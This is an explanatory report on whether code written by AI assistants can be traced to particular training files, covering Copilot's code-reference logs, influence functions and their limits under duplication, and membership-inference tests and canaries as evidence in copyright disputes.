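A match in Copilot's code references does not by itself show copying. In GitHub's instructions for checking that references work, the programmer types the start of a function called `fizzBuzz`, and Copilot should complete it with code common enough to match a public repository. FizzBuzz is a beginners' exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces multiples of three and five with words. In one sample log entry from GitHub, the solution matches two files, one under version 3 of the GPL and one with no licence found. Nobody would conclude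 that Copilot took the exercise from the GPL project, but an entry for real copying would look the same.

In a longer example in its documentation, Microsoft submits a simple game in which the arrow keys move a red rectangle around a window, and its service detects protected code. The result lists five repositories, with names such as "pygame-tutorial" and "Pygame-Learning-Module". All five programmers were evidently following the same lesson, which someone else may have written. The service found no licence for any of the files. The lack of a licence does not give permission to copy them, and a programmer who wants to credit the original author cannot tell from the result who that is.

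A match often lists dozens or hundreds of repositories, and GitHub acknowledges that their licences sometimes conflict. The list can't show which copy is the original, and the original may not be on it, since the code may have come from a book, a forum or a private project. GitHub also keeps refreshing its index after a model's training ends, so a matching file may be newer than the model and therefore can't have been its source. The file may even contain an earlier Copilot suggestion that another programmer accepted and published.

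The programmer's own code can also contribute to a match. The filter compares the suggestion together with the surrounding code, and in the 2021 study GitHub counted any overlap that extended into what the user had already written. If someone pastes in half of a public function and Copilot finishes it, the match is real, but much of the matching code came from the prompt, so an expert needs to know which part the model wrote.

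Assistants that name their sources by other means can be less accurate. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* cites a study in which Bifolco and colleagues examined the links that Gemini and Bing Copilot attach to generated code. Up to 48% of Gemini's links were unrelated to the code.

The companies draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of match. Salva writes that Copilot's suggestions are never copied and pasted from a repository, and that the filter guards against cases where the model "even coincidentally" produces matching code. Amazon's Kiro guide describes a reference as information about "the source Kiro used to generate a recommendation", and its Q guide uses the same wording. A text match alone does not establish either account. Liu, Blanton and colleagues are more careful. They assume that training documents that share wording with an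 answer are likely to have influenced it, but warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as its causes.

A search of the training data is still useful evidence of what caused an output when the match is long and the count is low. If a forty-line function occurs in only one training file and the model writes it from a short prompt, there are few explanations other than that the model memorized it from that file. If the function occurs ten thousand times, the search can't show which copy the model learned it from. Even a count of one is not conclusive, since Pythia completed a string of medical abbreviations before it had trained on that string.

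### Filter logs in a dispute

A log entry from Copilot in a JetBrains editor records the date and time the programmer accepted the suggestion, the file and position where it was inserted, and the licence and web address of each match. In GitHub's examples, the address identifies a commit, a saved version of the repository, so both sides of a dispute can retrieve the exact text that the filter matched. The entry is good evidence that an assistant supplied the code, that the code matched that file, and that the programmer accepted it, which would counter a defence that an employee typed it from scratch.

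A logged match does not show that the programmer knew about it. In JetBrains editors, the programmer has to open a log file and search for a particular phrase to find the match. Copilot Chat in Visual Studio provides better evidence because it logs the details only when the programmer clicks "View matches", so an entry means that someone asked to see the licences.

The log cannot prove that the model trained on the listed file, for the reasons already given, or that other code in the project is original. Copilot does not check code that the programmer wrote or suggestions that the programmer altered. It records references for inline suggestions only if the setting is "Allow", so a company that chose the stricter setting will have no such record of them. GitHub promises to defend business customers against copyright claims if they use the stricter setting, or if they allow matches and comply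 with the cited licences.

The cloud agent leaves the most useful records. According to GitHub's application card, its commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and each commit message includes a permanent link to the session log. An investigator can trace a disputed line to the session that produced it and see whether the filter reported a match and which file matched. Repeating the search later may give a different result because GitHub refreshes the index, so a party that expects a dispute should save the matched files as well as the log.

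## Influence functions: estimating which training examples mattered

A search index can find files that resemble an output, but it cannot show whether the output depended on any of them. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how much less likely the output would have been if one training example had been missing. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to see how single data points affect a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. If the estimates were reliable, they would be natural evidence for an author who claims that code generated by a model came from a particular file.

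### The formula

Call the model's output, together with its prompt, the query z′, and call one training example z. The model's weights at the end of training are θ*. The loss L(θ*, z) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text z, so likely text has a low loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of z on z′ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z).$$

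The last factor is the training example's gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the example's loss changes as that weight changes. The list describes which way the example pushes the weights during training. H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight, and it describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ*. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a shift in the weights. The shift is small where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the training data hold the weights in place, and large where the loss is flat. The first factor is the query gradient, the rate at which the query's loss changes with each weight. The symbol ⊤ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

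The formula follows from a small change to training. Suppose there are n training examples with an average loss J, and the trainer adds ε times the loss of z to J. The best weights, $\theta_\epsilon$, now depend on ε, and at those weights the slope of J exactly offsets the slope of the added term:

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)=-\epsilon\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_\epsilon,z).$$

At ε = 0, the weights change with ε at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(θ*, z). Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the query's loss changes by about 𝓘(z, z′)/n. A positive score means the output would be less likely without the example, and a negative score means it would be more likely.

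### Approximating the curvature

A model with eight billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. Even the gradients are too large to store for every training example, so researchers compress each one by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, but the index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

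GradSim, the method that needs the least computation, leaves out the Hessian. It scores a training example by how closely its compressed gradient points in the same direction as the query's. Chang and colleagues' TrackStar estimates curvature from the compressed gradients themselves, and gives less weight to directions in which gradients are large across many training passages and queries. For example, if every query has the form "X is located in the following country", the shared wording affects the score less and the particular place affects it more.

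K-FAC approximates the curvature more faithfully. It treats the network's layers as independent, so each weight matrix gets its own block of the table, and it builds each block from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small tables have about ten million in total. This shortcut assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent. EK-FAC keeps the same structure but remeasures the curvature in each direction, which takes another pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from this correction and used K-FAC.

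They and Chang and colleagues also divide each gradient by its length, because otherwise long passages with large gradients outrank relevant ones. The resulting score is a cosine between −1 and 1. It can rank training examples, but it no longer estimates how much the output's probability would change.

### Assumptions that fail in large networks

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and a large network has many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The standard fix is to use a related matrix with no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that the score then estimates how the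 finished model would respond to extra weight on an example while staying close to its current weights and predictions. They checked their EK-FAC scores against that response, but did not test how well it matches the effect of training without the example. A high score therefore shows that the finished model is sensitive to the example, but not that the model would have failed to learn the code without it.

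Even exact retraining gives a noisy estimate of one example's influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network retrained many times, leaving out one example at a time. Random variation between runs swamped the effect of the missing example, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. The effect appeared only in averages over many retrained models. In a model with billions of training examples, one missing example is unlikely to make any statistically significant difference, according to *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024).

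The largest studies also do not account for fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence in smaller pretrained models. Models also memorize code during fine-tuning, so an influence score computed this way could attribute a commercial assistant's output to the wrong stage of its training.

### A test with known answers

Until recently, nobody had checked at the scale of pretraining whether high-scoring examples have the property that explains an output. Sindlinger and colleagues did so in November 2026. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without the sentences that carry the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The experiment shows that the answers to these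 questions came from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences at the top.

The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each question, the researchers ranked about five million sentences. On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the others for most combinations of pattern, method and data size. With the best method, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about half for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the share was at most 35% on general text and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest.

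Most of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but may still help a model learn to match pronouns to nouns. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which rank high because dividing by length magnifies a single mention in a short text. An influence ranking can therefore list text that helped the model but omit the source of the particular answer.

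The ranking behind these percentages also used a contrast between right and wrong answers, which an accuser would often lack. The researchers subtracted each sentence's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, the method needed this contrast to find the right sentences. An expert could try something similar with code, for example by ranking training files by how much more they support Quake's constant than Lomont's, but Sindlinger and colleagues tested only grammar and facts.

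The retraining step revealed another difficulty for accusers, because much of the model's knowledge survived the removal of its apparent source. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported well. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names, and many that mentioned only one, the retrained model still got about 400 of those facts right. The passages that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed also survived deletion.

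### Influence and keyword search

An author who only wants to find the document that contains a piece of text may do better with a keyword search than with influence functions. BM25, for example, ranks documents by the query words they contain, with more credit for rare words. Chang and colleagues compared it with TrackStar on an eight-billion-weight model and the 160 billion tokens of web text it was trained on, looking for passages that stated each of about 5,400 facts.

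| Measure | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Facts with such a passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Rise in the fact's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that influenced the model. For example, the top passage for the Munich Symphony Orchestra's home country was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. A separate model judged whether passages stated a fact. It was wrong in roughly one in eight cases checked by hand, far too few to account for the gap.

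The last row of the table measures the effect of showing the finished model a passage once more. A passage that the model absorbed early in training may have little effect when shown again, even if it was the original source. The measure therefore favours influence methods, and it doesn't establish that the passages TrackStar found were the ones that mattered when the model first learned the fact.

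Keyword search was less dominant in the controlled experiment. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on one other pattern, and did worse on the rest, including facts. Its poor result on facts came partly from the subtraction, which left little to search for except the name of the answer. BM25 improved substantially without the subtraction. Text search has the advantage for copied code, because the output itself is a long and distinctive string of words.

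### Large models, memorized quotes and code

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found no clear copying in the many assistant answers they reviewed, then tested famous passages to check that their method could detect copying. For the opening of *Anna Karenina* and for the Gettysburg Address, the 100 highest-scoring training sequences all contained near-identical text. Influence functions can thus detect plain memorization, at least of texts that many documents repeat.

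Another query was a binary search, a standard algorithm for finding an item in a sorted list, with the variables renamed to single letters. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential sequence only repeated the letters. For the model with 52 billion weights, the highest-ranked sequences included a quicksort and, in third place, a binary search in Java. The larger model seemed to draw on code with the same logic in another language. A text comparison would not have linked the two, but the Java programmer would have a weak claim to be the source, since the algorithm is in many textbooks. The Java file's score was 0.015, which means that adding another copy of it to the training data would make the output about 1.5% more likely.

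Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in two models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million documents by estimated influence for each of 80 questions. A document that stated the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For arithmetic and algebra questions, such documents almost never ranked that high, even when the sample contained them. The high-ranking documents instead showed how to do the calculation, often in code. For example, a JavaScript function for the equation of a line ranked highly for questions about slopes. If models write ordinary code in the same way, most of their output is influenced slightly by many training documents and has no single source.

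The five million documents were only a sample. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining the model. Chang and colleagues avoided this by computing each compressed gradient once and reusing it for every question, which required the 87-terabyte index. An accuser who relies on a sample cannot rule out that the real source is outside it.

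Tools built to attribute generated code use text similarity instead. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes its results as the snippets "most likely to have influenced the model's output", but the system only searches the training data for similar code. Chang and colleagues found that the most similar document and the most influential one are often different, so these results do not measure influence, though they may be exactly what an author needs to find a licence or a name.

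### When a hundred files contain the same snippet

Scores for single examples are misleading when many training files contain the same snippet, for the same reason that leaving out one copy of the Quake function would reveal almost nothing. If 100 files contain the snippet, each owner's file appears to have made no difference, although the model would not have written the snippet if all 100 had been left out. Philosophers and lawyers call an effect with more than enough causes overdetermined.

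A toy model with one weight, w, shows the size of the problem. It writes the snippet with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Without the snippet in the training data, w is −4 and p is 1.8%. Each copy pushes w up with a force of 1 − p, so the push fades as the model gets better at predicting the snippet. The rest of the data pull w back with a force equal to its distance from −4. With k copies, training therefore ends where

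$$k(1-p)=w+4.$$

Solving this equation with and without the copies gives the following figures.

| Copies | Probability of the snippet | Fall if one copy goes | That fall times the number of copies | Fall if all copies go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 57.1% | 3.3 points | 33 points | 55.3 points |
| 100 | 93.4% | 0.06 points | 5.8 points | 91.6 points |

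When the training data contains 100 copies of a snippet, the snippet appears in nearly every output, but each copy's effect is about a fiftieth of what a lone copy would have. These 100 effects add up to only 6% of the copies' combined effect. The influence formula gives the same answer for any one of the 100 copies. Both gradients in the formula are small because the model already predicts the snippet well, and the many copies add curvature that keeps the weight from moving much.

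Real models behave in a similar way. The *Anna Karenina* line was clearly memorized, but the highest score for any sequence containing it was 0.009, so one more copy would have made the line less than 1% more likely. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact less often for the most common facts than for moderately common ones. They suggest, among other possible reasons, that the model learned the most common facts early and that little of their gradient remained at the end of training. *Integrated Influence* (2025) notes more generally that removing an example erases only the information that no other example shares.

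Dividing gradients by their length hides how small they are, so a method such as TrackStar may still rank all 100 copies at the top. Their order would mean little, since they contain the same text.

### Scoring the copies as a group

The obvious remedy is to score all the copies together, most simply by adding up their individual scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared such sums with the real effect of removing groups of examples from the training data of small statistical classifiers. The sums ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99, but tended to underestimate how much each group mattered.

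Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples. If u_i is the shift that example i causes, computed as H⁻¹ times its gradient, u_S is the sum of these shifts over a group S, f is the loss on the query and H_f is the curvature of that loss, then the estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^{2}}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,$$

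where N is the number of training examples. The first term is the usual sum. The second grows when examples push the model in the same direction, and for 100 identical copies it contains 10,000 equal pairs. On six combinations of small models and datasets, the new estimate tracked retraining substantially better than the sum did.

It would help less with heavily duplicated code, because it still starts from the trained weights and assumes that the shifts add up. In the toy model with 100 copies, the plain sum predicts that removing them all would lower the snippet's probability from 93% to 88%. The added term lowers the prediction to 86%, but the true figure is 1.8%. When a model has fully learned a snippet, an estimate based on its trained weights gives little idea of how it would behave if it had never seen the snippet.

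Someone also has to decide which files belong to the group. Ranking examples one by one and taking the top of the list can miss the most influential set, because examples can amplify or cancel each other's effects, as *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves for one kind of data. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) offers an efficient exact search, but only for certain statistical models much simpler than a neural network. This is a smaller obstacle for copied code, since a clone detector can collect the copies before anyone computes a score.

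### The case for influence functions

Defenders of influence functions can point to experiments in which the scores identified data that mattered. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored every sentence in a Wikipedia collection for its effect on how models handled 15 grammatical patterns. They set aside sentences that contained the pattern itself, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and the drop was larger for all 15 patterns in all five models. Removing the sentences ranked highest by BM25, which measures word overlap, did less damage, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain the result.

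The experiment is good evidence that influence functions can identify large sets of useful training data, but it provides little information about any one of the 60,000 sentences. Dai and colleagues also had to train about 250 more models, which was feasible because each had only 67 million weights. The much smaller set of experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs. Nobody could repeat either design on a commercial assistant to investigate a single complaint.

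Estimators are also improving. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model slightly towards an output and another slightly away from it, then looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two copies. The method doesn't compute a gradient for every example, and its scores agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

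For a developer who wants to improve a model, a list of likely contributors is useful even if some entries are wrong, because the developer can easily test them and discard the bad ones. When Chang and colleagues traced the mistakes of an eight-billion-weight model, they found passages that supported 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, and many of those answers were acceptable. For instance, the model said Ricky Gervais was an actor, while the answer key listed only comedian. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the methods should be judged by how well they guide decisions about training data, and that their distinctive value is explanation. A method can guide those decisions without correctly identifying one owner's file.

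### From a score to a name or a payment

Anyone using influence functions to identify the source of an output needs the model's weights and training data, which the developer of a commercial assistant normally keeps private. They also need separate proof that a particular file was in the training data, because the formula can score any text. Grosse and colleagues used it to score sequences that they had written themselves and the model had never seen. A high score means that the file would have supported the output if the model had trained on it.

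The method would then need an error rate for the claim that a particular file or group of copies caused a particular output. The share of correct sentences among the ten highest-ranked does not measure this, and for facts that share was at most about a third. A developer could withhold a random sample of repositories from training and measure how often the scores wrongly attribute outputs to them. For a disputed snippet, the strongest check would still be to retrain the model repeatedly without any of the copies.

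Sharing payment among owners is harder still, because it depends on the size of each contribution, not just their ranking. Dividing scores by length removes that information, and raw scores shrink as copies multiply. The toy model reproduces a snippet that appears once in its training data about one time in 22. If payments were proportional to raw scores, that snippet's owner would receive roughly 1,400 times as much as any owner of a snippet that the model reproduces nearly every time. The gap is wider than the drops in the table suggest, because raw scores measure proportional changes in probability, not changes in percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

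The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this distortion. It credits each contributor with the average difference it would make by joining, taken over all the orders in which the contributors could join. For 100 identical copies, the 91.6 points would divide into equal shares of about 0.9 each. But computing it for real files means estimating the effect of many subsets of the data, usually by retraining, which does not scale to large models. It would also give the programmer who wrote the snippet the same share as each of the 99 who pasted it, because the copies have the same text and therefore the same influence. Identifying the original author would require checking the files' histories and licences.

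## Testing whether a model has seen or stored a given file

An influence score for a file is meaningful only if the model trained on that file. In membership inference, an expert measures how the model responds to a known file and tries to determine from the response whether the file was in the training set. A positive result would be relevant to what lawyers call access, the defendant's opportunity to copy the work. Other researchers look for signs of memorization in the network's weights and internal states.

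### The likelihood-ratio test

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied classifiers, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. A model responds slightly differently to inputs it trained on, and they trained a second model to recognize the difference. For a language model, the usual signal is the average loss per token, which tends to be lower on training text. But a plain loop over a list has a low loss in any competent code model, whether or not the model trained on the file containing it.

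To correct for this, the likelihood-ratio test (LiRA) compares the model with others of the same design. The expert trains many models, half of them on data that include the file x and half on data that do not. The second half are the reference models. If ℓ(x) is the accused model's loss on the file, the score is

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell(x))},$$

where p_in and p_out are bell curves fitted to the losses of the two groups.

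Suppose losses on a file are normally distributed, with an average of 0.50 for models trained on it, 0.56 for models not trained on it, and a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. If the accused model's loss is 0.50, that result is about three times as likely if the model trained on the file as if it did not, which is weak evidence. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the expert must flag only losses below 0.467, and only 20% of the models trained on the file have losses that low.

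Research papers usually report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test in the example has an AUC of 0.86, which seems good, yet it misses four members in five. AUC averages over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all non-members, but an accuser needs to know how many members the test catches when false positives are rare.

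### How well the strongest tests work

LiRA takes a lot of compute, so for years researchers had tried it only on small models and datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and a billion parameters on web text. When they trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 on the billion-parameter model. Training a smaller model for ten passes over the same data raised the AUC to 0.797, but developers seldom train that way.

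Half of all the candidate examples were in the training data. Of the 1,000 that LiRA scored highest for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training data, and the test wrongly identified the other 287. For many examples in the training data, the test's result was close to random and could change if the developer trained the same model again with the data in a different order. A high score also did not mean that the model would reproduce the text. The most easily extracted of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

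A better reference model does not solve the problem. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, for which the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and their order. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining and swapped in their own documents, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The original model, whose training was otherwise identical, served as a nearly perfect reference model.

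One document from each of 4,832 previously unseen pairs was inserted into the training data once, and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. This effect was small compared with the variation between documents. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined score raised this to 8.8%. At the 3.8% detection rate, if half of the suspected documents were in the training data, 79% of the flags would be correct, but if only one in 500 were, fewer than 1% would be.

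The test works much better on repeated documents. It caught 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of scientific papers that the researchers inserted once, twice, four and eight times, respectively, at the same false positive rate. Those figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. The type of document also matters. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Banaei and colleagues did not insert source code, so it isn't known whether the detection rate for functions would be closer to that for posts or papers.

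Pooling evidence across a collection works much better. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. A software project has dozens of files, so its owner might hope to test the project as a whole, but would need equally good matches that the developer had not used and a close reference model. When the only reference was the public checkpoint from before the last training stage, the test needed 87 pairs. Matching matters because the model also got better at predicting scientific papers that had not been inserted into its training data. Their log-probability rose by 0.042 per token, and insertion added only another 0.023. Without matching, an owner could mistake training on similar projects for training on this one.

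### Tests built for code

Code offers clues about training data that prose lacks, because programmers choose names freely while the programming language fixes much of the rest. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) presents TraWiC, which hides a file's variable, function and class names, its strings and its comments one at a time, and asks the model to fill each gap. Names must match the original exactly, but strings and comments need only match roughly. A classifier then uses the number of successes to predict whether the file was in the model's training data.

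TraWiC correctly classified 83.87% of Python files from The Stack, the collection from which the training data for the 1.1-billion-parameter model SantaCoder was drawn. It flagged 89.08% of the files that were in the training data, but also 28.4% of those that were not. The published rates imply that about 70% of the test files were in the training data, so flagging every file would have been right about 70% of the time. If only one file in a hundred were in the training data, about 3% of TraWiC's flags would be correct. For whole projects, one setting flagged 99.19% of those in the training data and 97% of the others. Majdinasab and colleagues do not find this alarming, since most of the projects were in the training data and other files from a flagged project may have been used. But the false flags would alarm a developer accused on the basis of one.

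The files TraWiC had to recognize as absent from SantaCoder's training data were ones that SantaCoder's makers had dropped for having too few or too many comments. Since TraWiC relies partly on comments, it may have learned in part to tell well-documented files from the rest, rather than training files from unseen ones.

*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvPrompt-MIA, which changes the prompt and checks whether the model still completes the code in the same way. The method inserts loops that never run, unused variables and debugging messages, or changes names in the code. A model that trained on the code should be less affected by these changes. The paper reports AUCs up to 102% higher than those of earlier methods, but it assumes that the tester already knows roughly a fifth of the training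 set.

*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared nine tests on eight open code models. The members were functions from published training collections, and the non-members came from GitHub code written after the models were released. The table gives averages for Python.

| Test | AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.612 | 10.6% |
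| Least likely tokens only (Min-K%++) | 0.595 | 11.5% |
| Comparison with a smaller model | 0.583 | 14.0% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | 0.565 | 9.0% |
| ReCaLL | 0.796 | 28.1% |

ReCaLL measures how the probability a model assigns to a function changes when unrelated code comes before it. Its lead over other tests is partly an artefact, because Li and colleagues took the unrelated code from the same recent projects as the non-members (functions outside the training data), and the two shared wording.

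Even the weak results may overstate how well the tests detect membership. When Li and colleagues replaced the non-members with code from 2026, the AUC of the simplest test rose from 0.578 to 0.738. The models and members had not changed, so the test was responding to the age of the code. The test also scored higher on the two CodeLlama models than on the other six, although CodeLlama's documentation does not establish that it trained on the member functions.

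*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes using membership detectors on students' coding assignments. A positive result would suggest at most that the model knows the exercise, since a student who wrote the standard solution unaided would get the same result.

### Why the false positive rate is out of reach

Better tests would not meet the objection of Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. They imagine a developer who gathers a training set and flips a coin to decide whether to remove the disputed file x. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags x after the developer has removed it:

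$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big].$$

Here D₀ is the training set without x, T is the test's score, and S is the range of scores that counts as a positive. The probability is over the models f that training on D₀ could have produced. Estimating it requires training such models, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial assistant.

Researchers have tried to get round this by running the test on files that the model certainly did not train on, but that measures the false positive rate for those files, not for x. Suppose that a model trained without x would, by chance, have a low loss on x half the time, but always have a high loss on every other file. A test on the other files would show no false positives, although the true rate for x is 50%. Files written after the model's release also differ from x in style and subject, as Li and colleagues found with code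 from 2026. Comparing files from just before and just after the cutoff reduces that difference, but it does not help with older code, and the developer may have collected the relevant source long before the official cutoff.

An author might instead compare the probability a model assigns to the published file with the probability it assigns to drafts that never left their computer. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on everything except her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because many web pages discuss him. Similarly, a model trained without id Software's file for Quake's square root function would still assign 0x5F3759DF a higher probability than other constants if its training data included forum posts about it.

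In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe a hypothetical court case in which an auditor presents a positive test to a judge. The accused company runs the same test on very similar files that were never in the training data, and the test flags many of them too. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorized, but not which of them it trained on.

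Zhang and colleagues' argument is about secret training, not membership tests in general. Banaei and colleagues could measure a false positive rate because the institute had published everything. A second official run with the data in another order was almost as good a reference as the exact one, recovering 92% of its advantage over chance. Even with a sound false positive rate, the test missed most individual documents. Where the data are public, an author can search them instead.

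### Canaries and other planted evidence

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof, and the cleanest is a canary, a random string that an author plants in a file before publishing it. Suppose a programmer draws a nine-digit number at random and puts it in a comment. Later, an expert compares the model's loss on that number with its loss on the alternatives that the programmer could have drawn. If 𝒳 is the set of possible numbers and the test requires the real one to rank among the best k, then

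$$\text{FPR}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the model did not train on the randomly drawn number, the draw had no effect on the model. At most k of the numbers in 𝒳 can rank among the model's best k, so the drawn number is one of them with probability at most k/|𝒳|. The test needs no reference model, and a sample of the alternatives is enough to estimate the rank. If a positive result requires the real number to rank in the best 1%, the false positive rate is at most 1%.

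The bound holds only if the draw was random and the number is useless to others, so that it doesn't spread into other writing. A programmer should therefore record how and when they drew it. If someone else copies the file with its comment, a positive result shows that the model trained on some copy, though not necessarily the programmer's own.

Canaries are better at avoiding false accusations than at detecting real use. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted chosen sequences into the training data of Pythia models and found that word-for-word memorization required considerable repetition. Well-trained models also memorized shuffled sequences less readily than ordinary text, so a random number in one comment may not be memorized. Model developers who strip comments or rewrite files would remove the canary unintentionally. Authors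 also cannot add a canary to code that model developers have already collected.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries disguised as ordinary material, including code patterns, which would be harder to remove. It reports an overall AUC of 0.892 and, for one configuration with a 10% canary injection rate, a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures come from simulations calibrated to earlier research and assume conditions that an ordinary author may not meet.

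Watermarking spreads the random signal across a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, the author's text favours the green ones, and an expert later counts them in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the signal when 5% of the training text was watermarked. One programmer's code is a far smaller share of any commercial training set, and words are harder to swap in code than in prose.

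They also accept extraction of long passages as evidence, and they give a rough bound on its false positive rate. The rate is at most about |𝒫|/|𝒰|, where 𝒫 is the set of prompts the accuser tried and 𝒰 is the set of plausible outputs, assuming that those outputs were equally likely to begin with. For code, that assumption is often badly wrong. After the first line of a standard sorting function, a few continuations are far more likely than all others, so 𝒰 is in effect tiny. The bound is useful for long, unusual code, and the accuser has to count every prompt tried, including those that failed.

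### When the developer discloses the data

When a developer discloses its training data, anyone can check directly whether a file is in it. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's published training data for overlaps of forty words or more with their candidate documents, and discarded 156 that matched. Courts can also obtain records that the public cannot. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on the use of books for training, rested entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

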